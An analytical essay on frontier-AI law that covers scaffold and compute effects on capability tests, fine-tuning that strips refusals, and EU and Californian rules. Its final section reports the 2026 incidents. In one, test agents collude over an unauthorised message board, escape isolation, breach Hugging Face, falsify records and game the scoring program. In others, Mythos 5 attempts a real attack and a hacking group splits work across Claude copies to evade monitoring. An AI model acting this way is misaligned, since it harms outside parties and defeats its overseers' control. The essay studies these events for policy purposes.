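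The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the other harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

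The gain came almost entirely from the system around the model, through better memory rather than more computing. The 62.7 percent run cost about $26,100, while the 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness at any setting.

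OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with an older model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Changing two settings raised the score to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support its finding.

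ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is more useful for judging danger, since customers can switch on the same features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented functions open to any software developer. It also reports, without giving details of the run, that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. If the result holds up, it is the more troubling example, because Nvidia did not make the model, and Anthropic's own tests might not have included a harness like Nvidia's.

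A third arrangement gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated space where it could write and run code. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules, then another to predict how patrols would move. The model was building part of its own scaffold, so testers who give a capable model a plain set of tools may find that it has improved them by the end of the run.

The results on these puzzle games show that a tester can run a capable model for a long time, at considerable expense, and still report a score more than 35 points below what another configuration would have given. A high score on the games does not show that a model is dangerous.

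### Longer running in cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published evidence closer to the harms that frontier laws address. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, covers work done with Irregular, which runs its own cyber evaluations. Testers normally cap the number of tokens or turns an agent may use. The caps seemed harmless while agents tended to get stuck early, because a larger budget did not help them get further.

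AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular raised its own to 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady improvement requires exponentially growing budgets. Even so, an attempt at the top limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive because evaluators must run many tasks many times, while an attacker may care about only one task.

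A follow-up later in the year, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated pace of progress over the past year was also about 60 percent faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it.

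Hard tasks need more tokens, so a token cap makes models fail the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the run at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to establish exact success rates. The gains were largest on tasks where an agent could check its own work by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

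### Deciding when a test has gone far enough

A tester who finds no dangerous ability needs a reason to believe that more effort would not have found one. One way to check is to run the model at a series of rising budgets and plot the results. If the curve is still climbing at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has flattened, the tester has reason to stop. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis.

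A flat curve shows a limit only for the configuration tested. Astra scored far lower in the Standard harness, at every level of reasoning effort, than it did with the adapter and no reasoning, so a tester who varied only the reasoning effort would have set its ceiling too low. Checking for this error means trying different scaffolds, and there is no natural point at which to stop.

UK AISI describes a stopping rule, proposed by Irregular, that is based on cost per success. The tester divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and repeats the calculation at different budgets. Cost per success should fall at first and then rise, as extra computing goes into runs that have already failed beyond recovery. The budget with the lowest cost per success is an efficient one. This rule suits a threat model in which the attacker is a criminal looking for profit, but a hostile state that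 needs to get into one particular network may be willing to pay far more.

Goemans and colleagues propose that the standard specify an attacker. They describe developers shifting from asking what a model can do at most to asking what an actor with given resources could get it to do in a given time. This makes testing finite, but the difficulty becomes choosing the actor. A developer that assumes a poorly funded amateur will finish testing sooner than one that assumes an intelligence service.

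European law addresses scaffolds and running time, so criticism that it covers only bare models is wrong on this point. Under the opening recitals of the European Commission's chapter of the Code, risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software into which a model may be integrated and the computing power available when it runs.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing to reveal unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting running time, scaffolding and tools. The provider must at least match the skill of the misusers in its own risk scenarios, and must match the expected use of the model with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes integrations the provider plans or is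 considering. It also includes those the provider knows others already use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own. If rivals' models already run inside coding agents, for example, testing only in a chat window would probably not be enough.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code also requires that test teams have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Some of this appears to match existing practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' published tests with Appendix 3.2, records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and scores that allow five attempts at a task.

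The weak points are what the provider knows and when, since nobody can match a scaffold that does not exist yet. The Code deals with this partly through a safety margin, but does not set its size. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a similar "safety buffer" in 2023, which would trigger protective measures at a level of capability below the dangerous one. Going by AISI's figures, an adequate margin might have to be large, since one meant for small errors would not cover an increase in horizon from 2 hours to 14.

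The Code may cause more trouble by letting a provider skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher on quick, inexpensive benchmarks. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so two models could score the same on a short test but differently on a long one. The provider must also know of no reason to expect greater risk and must allow for measurement error. These conditions should catch a careful company's mistakes, but it is less clear that they would catch those of a company in a hurry.

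A developer covered only by the American statutes could follow the European rules, or test with a plain interface and a small budget. Either approach would comply if the developer did what its own framework described.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Much of this evidence supports the objection that base models still limit what scaffolds can achieve. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, and they expect complex systems to gain more as base models improve. Davidson and colleagues found that some techniques do nothing until a model is large enough. When UK AISI ran different models with the same kind of scaffolding, the ability to use a large budget seemed to depend on the model. On ARC-AGI-3, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, a gain of about 55 points, while changing Astra's harness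 added 37 points.

Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as widely available models improve. This is persuasive for harms whose difficulty stays fixed. Unless a poorly defended hospital network improves its defences, the number of model and scaffold combinations capable of breaking into it can only grow. The reply is less persuasive for attacks on well-defended targets, where the defenders also have the latest models and an attacker may need the best one available.

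Both positions can be right, and together they imply that a base-model test is worth doing but goes out of date, probably faster for some kinds of harm than for others. AISI found that running time helps most where an agent gets fast and reliable feedback, as it does when it attacks software. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and the model cannot shorten that wait by thinking for longer. If the pattern holds, a pre-release result on cyberattack will go out of date sooner than one on biological weapons. That remains a guess, since the benchmarks in AISI's study covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare, but not laboratory work.

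## Fine-tuning by others after release

Unlike adding tools or running a model for longer, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the customer ends up using a different model from the one the developer tested. Most people fine-tune for ordinary reasons. A law firm may want drafts in its house style, and a hospital may want a model trained on its forms.

Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer sends examples, and the developer runs the training, keeps the weights and can check the examples first. With an open-weight model, anyone can train a copy without the developer knowing.

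### What happens to the safeguards

Developers generally teach models to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and further training can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any such request.

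They also trained both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions, to see whether it would weaken their safeguards by accident. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Llama 2's from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Both models are old and another AI model scored the answers, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that customers who mean no harm can weaken a model's safeguards.

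Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to selected unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 percent. The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the problem, so these are not rates for everyday use. Still, a company could not have guessed the result from the subject of its training data.

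A developer can estimate some of the risk from later fine-tuning before it releases a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company published the weights in August 2025. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and an outsider with better data might produce a more capable model.

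In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the initial training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. The models largely resisted learning this material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of it. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and they were far smaller than the models that frontier laws cover.

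### Who becomes the provider in Europe

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They draw on the EU's handbook of product law, under which a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its performance, purpose or type. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

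If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the fallback is a third of a fixed threshold, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. The smaller figure is based on the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose, which is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²² FLOP instead, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

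A modifier who crosses the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but these need to cover only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified it. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, so it could treat a developer that keeps the weights as having modified its own model. Any further training by a model's own provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer would therefore have to keep assessing the fine-tuned model for systemic risk.

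The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The one-third criterion still appears to be in place. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the end of July, describes the same 10²³ test in the guidelines and reports no change to the rule on modifiers.

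### An ordinary fine-tune and the one-third line

For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines offer an approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make its prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. If the model trains on the same text ten times, each token in it counts ten times.

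Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels. This would take 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times more.

The guidelines also include a method for converting compute into chip time. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. The last row of the table is based on an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour per chip.

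| | The company's fine-tune | One-third criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training tokens | 10 million | About 5.2 trillion |
| Chip time | About 14 hours | About 7 million hours |
| Rental cost | About $27 | About $14 million |

A real fine-tune would cost more, because a model this size has to be spread over many chips that spend time waiting for one another. The extra cost hardly affects the comparison, and the 30 percent error the Commission allows in compute estimates does not affect it either.

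The criterion can also be expressed in tokens instead of compute. The number of parameters is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out, and a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one, even if both modifiers used the same data.

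Measured this way, the modifications that defeated safeguards are tiny. In the Qi study, ten examples were enough to undo a model's refusals. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, the amount that the filtered models in the O'Brien study withstood, would still use only about 1/17,000 of the threshold compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

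The criterion also leaves open what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. If three firms each add 20 percent of the original compute, together they add 60 percent, but no single modification reaches the one-third threshold.

### California's two approaches

Under the final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for the result as a developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model at the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that compute minimum is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the fraction that the Commission adopted in 2025.

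Below that line, the bill treated the modified copy as a "covered model derivative" and extended the original developer's duty of reasonable care to it. When testing the model, the developer also had to consider what others might do to it after training. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, among other critics, objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. The objection was strongest for open models, whose developers cannot switch off other people's copies. The bill's shutdown requirement, however, covered only copies under the developer's control.

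SB 53 dropped both the cost threshold and the category of derivatives. Later training counts towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the developer does it. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the company has a frontier model. If it instead publishes the weights and a second company does the same additional training, the first company's total stays at 9 × 10²⁵ and the second's is apparently only 2 × 10²⁵. Neither company then has a frontier model, although the final weights could be identical.

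The second company could arguably be covered too, because the count begins with the original run and the company could be said to have trained a model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. But on that reading, a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a published model above the threshold would also be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report on release. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies. The laws in New York and Illinois leave the same uncertainty.

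### Why the Commission counted compute

A company planning a fine-tune can tell whether it is likely to become a provider by multiplying three numbers. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether their models are covered, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission wanted conditions that were simple to check because so many companies have to check them, and it did not think it feasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

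This spares small firms considerable work. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, the law firm and the hospital would each need a copyright policy and technical documentation for a model they had barely altered. With a systemic-risk model, they would also have to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Few would manage it, and many would probably stop fine-tuning or do it without telling anyone.

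The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures how much training someone did, while the danger depends on what the training changed. One of the Commission's reasons is that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk. But the result in *Emergent Misalignment* was also hard to foresee, and it came from a small fine-tune.

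CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes significant change as the core test and the one-third compute figure as a rule of thumb, and the Commission insists on assessing each case individually. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model has significantly changed its systemic risk, however much compute they used. Risk in the Act includes the probability of harm, and a model that refuses nothing makes some harms more likely.

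The guidelines also support a reply. When a provider contests a model's classification, the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the systemic risk, because it considers that the model still poses the risk and the provider must keep mitigating it. A modifier could therefore argue that removing safeguards does not change the model's systemic risk. The first argument seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but a small company could hardly be expected to anticipate it from a text that gives one third as the criterion.

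### What a behavioural test would need

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to decide whether a modified model has become a new one. A tester can measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Or a regulator can rely on proxies, such as the compute and data used for the modification. The European Commission (2025) lists the study among six that informed its guidelines, which use a proxy.

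Comparing capability profiles could miss the change that matters most, because a model that has lost its refusals may score the same as before on mathematics, coding and biology. Comparing individual answers would reveal the lost refusals, but it would also pick up the law firm's house style. A useful test would need to give some changes more weight than others, so its designers would have to decide in advance which behaviours matter. The questions would also have to go beyond the subject of the fine-tuning, since the *Emergent Misalignment* model misbehaved on topics unrelated to code.

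The modifier would also need a baseline. Either the original developer would have to publish its results on a shared set of questions, or the modifier would have to test both models under identical conditions. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the test would need enough repeats to separate a real change from chance. It would also need a rule for how large a change counts. A company would know whether it was a provider only after testing, which recreates the incentive not to look for problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about.

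A narrower rule could avoid some of this. Legislators could keep the compute threshold for the full set of duties and add one short check for anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version of a systemic-risk model. The check would test only whether the model refuses requests in the most dangerous areas. The law firm would be exempt because it uses its model only internally. The hosting site could run the check, so nobody would have to find each uploader, but copies shared privately would be missed. The Commission expects to revisit its approach as technology develops and may take benchmarks into account when deciding which models are general-purpose.

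### Open weights and duties that continue after release

European law requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the models' risks throughout their lifecycle. A company that has published a model's weights can improve the next version and warn people about the current one, but it cannot change the copies already downloaded. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. This might persuade the main hosting sites to remove it, but would do little about copies on private machines.

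Goemans and colleagues add that model-level governance largely depends on powerful closed models keeping a lead over open ones, which are harder to safeguard.

Licences offer little help. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must let anyone modify the model freely. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that threaten public safety, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning such a use.

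The original developer's best opportunity to act therefore comes before publication. The Commission excuses developers from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that they should foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. After the Qi study, no developer could plausibly call the loss of refusals through fine-tuning unforeseeable. A developer that took this seriously would judge its model by what the model can do after a hostile fine-tune, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It could then withhold the weights, or remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing them.

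## Interacting agents and use before release in the 2026 incidents

Even if a developer tests a model with every likely scaffold and after every likely fine-tune, it may still not know how a thousand copies will behave once they can interact. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when agents it was testing separately began to work together and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the activity. The case therefore raises the questions of whether frontier law accounts for groups of agents and whether it covers what a developer does with a model before releasing it.

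### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies multi-agent failures by whether the agents share the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. But when the two models shared a road, they failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2.

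Conflict, broadly defined, happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for any. Lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery are human examples. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as rival sellers' pricing programs can do by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

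- *Information asymmetries*: agents hold private information, which can lead to deception or failed bargains.
- *Network effects*: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- *Selection pressures*: training, or competition between the people using agents, favours bad behaviour.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
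- *Commitment and trust*: agents cannot make credible promises and so miss agreements that would benefit all of them.
- *Emergent agency*: the group has goals or abilities that no member has.
- *Multi-agent security*: groups make new attacks possible and give attackers more to aim at.

They leave out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single agent. The same test is useful for real incidents, because an incident may involve many agents without being caused by their number.

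*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves mathematically that safe agents can form an unsafe group. It defines a group as unsafe if any member, at any step, asks to run one of a set of dangerous programs. It constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, each of which is safe alone on every input. The pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j. With a hundred agents in each family, a tester could find all 200 safe individually and still face 10,000 possible pairs with one agent from each family, 100 of them unsafe. The proof uses agents designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

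### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked for the effect in commercial models. They gave twelve tasks to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies with different roles. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consultant's proposal for a client in a situation based on an American enforcement case. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, which Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a program, such as one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

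Another AI model scored the proposals for business value and, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion.

The teams scored higher than the single agent on business but an average of 2.92 points lower on ethics. The single agent refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. On a proposal to raise painkiller sales, the single agent scored 5.16 and the teams 3.42. On the lending task, according to a summary on Anthropic's research blog, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, both out of 1, and the team's scores were nearly the reverse.

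Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the division of labour. Each agent worked on a narrow piece and lost track of concerns about the whole project. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Adding reviewers to the team did not close the gap.

People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap, though their scores correlated only moderately with the AI judge's (0.57). The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist, and they chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. The experiment is good evidence that a model's good conduct may not carry over to a team of its copies. It doesn't show that teams are more dangerous in the areas frontier laws cover, such as weapons.

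In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues ask deployers to test how agents behave together even when each has passed its own tests, and ask developers to work out how errors could spread between agents. Developers publish few results from this kind of testing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples in developers' system cards: a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the report by Hammond and colleagues.

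### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To learn the most its models could do, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and the third works for Redwood Research. In a shorter account, Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal research model.

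According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also entered an application on another company's cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th, connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th and went public on the 21st.

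OpenAI had earlier chances to notice what the agents were doing, and its own chronology supports the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI says its responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, which erased the message board, though the leaders of the response did not yet understand what the board was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

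The evidence is better about the agents than about the staff. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They spent six days at the company and read its records of the agents' reasoning, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information and set the scope, which left out its safeguards and its response, so what the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself.

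It is uncertain whether the number of agents caused the breach. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. OpenAI published reasoning in which agents deferred to the group. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have amplified existing bad behaviour. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which cooperating agents found about as many software flaws as separate ones did with the same amount of computing.

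OpenAI's explanation starts with a training run that contributed to the internal model, during which unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the testing environment both became more common. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work in authorised teams. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Selection pressure and emergent agency fit this explanation best among Hammond and colleagues' seven factors.

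### Two cases for comparison

On 4 August, according to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack on open-source software during a cybersecurity test. Copies of the model in separate runs had also coordinated with one another. Anderson thinks this case is less serious than OpenAI's. Another difference, which matters for the law, is that a government body rather than the developer was running the model.

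The other case is the state-sponsored espionage campaign run on Claude, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group, GTG-1002, split the work among many copies of the model so that none was given the whole campaign, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise it. The model was already on sale, and humans had chosen the goal.

The table applies the European and Californian rules to each event. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 2027. "Internal-use duties" means duties that apply to a developer's own use of its model.

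| Event | Was a model on the market? | Did internal-use duties apply? | Was it reportable, by whom and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised activity inside the company, May to early July 2026 | Mainly unreleased research models | California: probably, though the law does not say whether training and tests are "use" | California: probably not, since nobody was hurt. EU: probably not |
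| Breach of Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Not the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 5 percent of the activity, was not an internal-only model | The same | California: arguably, by OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services. EU: by OpenAI to the AI Office, if the model was in scope |
| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test, announced 4 August 2026 | The question matters little in California, and in the EU it decides whether the Act applies | Probably not, since an outside body was running it | Probably not, since the attack was only an attempt. The institute has no duty under either law |
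| GTG-1002's use of Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Yes | No | California: its law was not yet in force. EU: arguably, by Anthropic to the AI Office |

### Why the breach may not have been reportable

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and breaking into another company's servers is not one of them. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was presumably far below a billion dollars, which would rule out the provision on catastrophic risk. That leaves the provision on a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

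There is some evidence of deception. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified records, all of them small trials. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply, since ExploitGym tests hacking. But according to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their answers. A court would have to decide whether deceiving a company's scoring program counts as deceiving the company. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which would help a regulator argue that it does.

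If the provision applied, OpenAI had 15 days to report after discovering the incident. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. Counting from the late-May observation, the deadline had long passed by the time of that announcement. Whether OpenAI had to report at all depended on small experiments in falsifying records, and very little on the intrusion into Hugging Face.

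The European test fits the facts better. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving serious harm to health, property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, and data theft does not fit that definition well. The Code of Practice goes further by calling on signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July. This duty applies, however, only if the Act covers the model.

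### Does European law cover unreleased models?

Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models and testing before release. The Act's duties on models with systemic risk would be relevant, but they might not cover an incident in a developer's own test environment. In his view, the Digital Services Act offers little help either. It requires designated platforms and search engines to manage certain systemic risks, but an internal model is not part of the service it regulates.

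The Act's text strongly supports him. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by escaping a laboratory test, which is hard to fit into that definition.

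Other provisions, however, cover a model's whole lifecycle. Under the Code, signatories should assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, both before and after a model reaches the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the lifecycle as starting with the model's large pre-training run. Recital 97 exempts a company's own models when they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

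These provisions can be reconciled with Article 2(8) if the duties are read as covering a model's development only when the provider goes on to release it. A provider that is going to sell a model must have managed its risks during development, and the AI Office can ask how it did so. If the provider never sells the model, the duties do not apply. On this reading, Huijts is right about a prototype that stays in the laboratory, and the Code is right about a future product. A recital or a voluntary code could not override an exclusion in the Act's articles.

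Even so, OpenAI's case might fall within the Act, because the guidelines treat a provider's further training of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not say whether the two came from the same training run. If they did, the internal model could legally be a later version of a released one. A simpler argument for applying the Act is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the exclusion for testing before release cannot cover a model already on the European market. Its share of the activity was small, but the reporting duty in the Code depends on the model's involvement and sets no minimum share.

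In practice little would have followed in July, because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

### What California requires before release

SB 53 avoids this difficulty because its duties begin when a company starts to train a frontier model. Among other subjects, a framework must cover models circumventing oversight during internal use, which describes the July events well. OpenAI has not published the internal model's training compute, but for a model of that scale it probably exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

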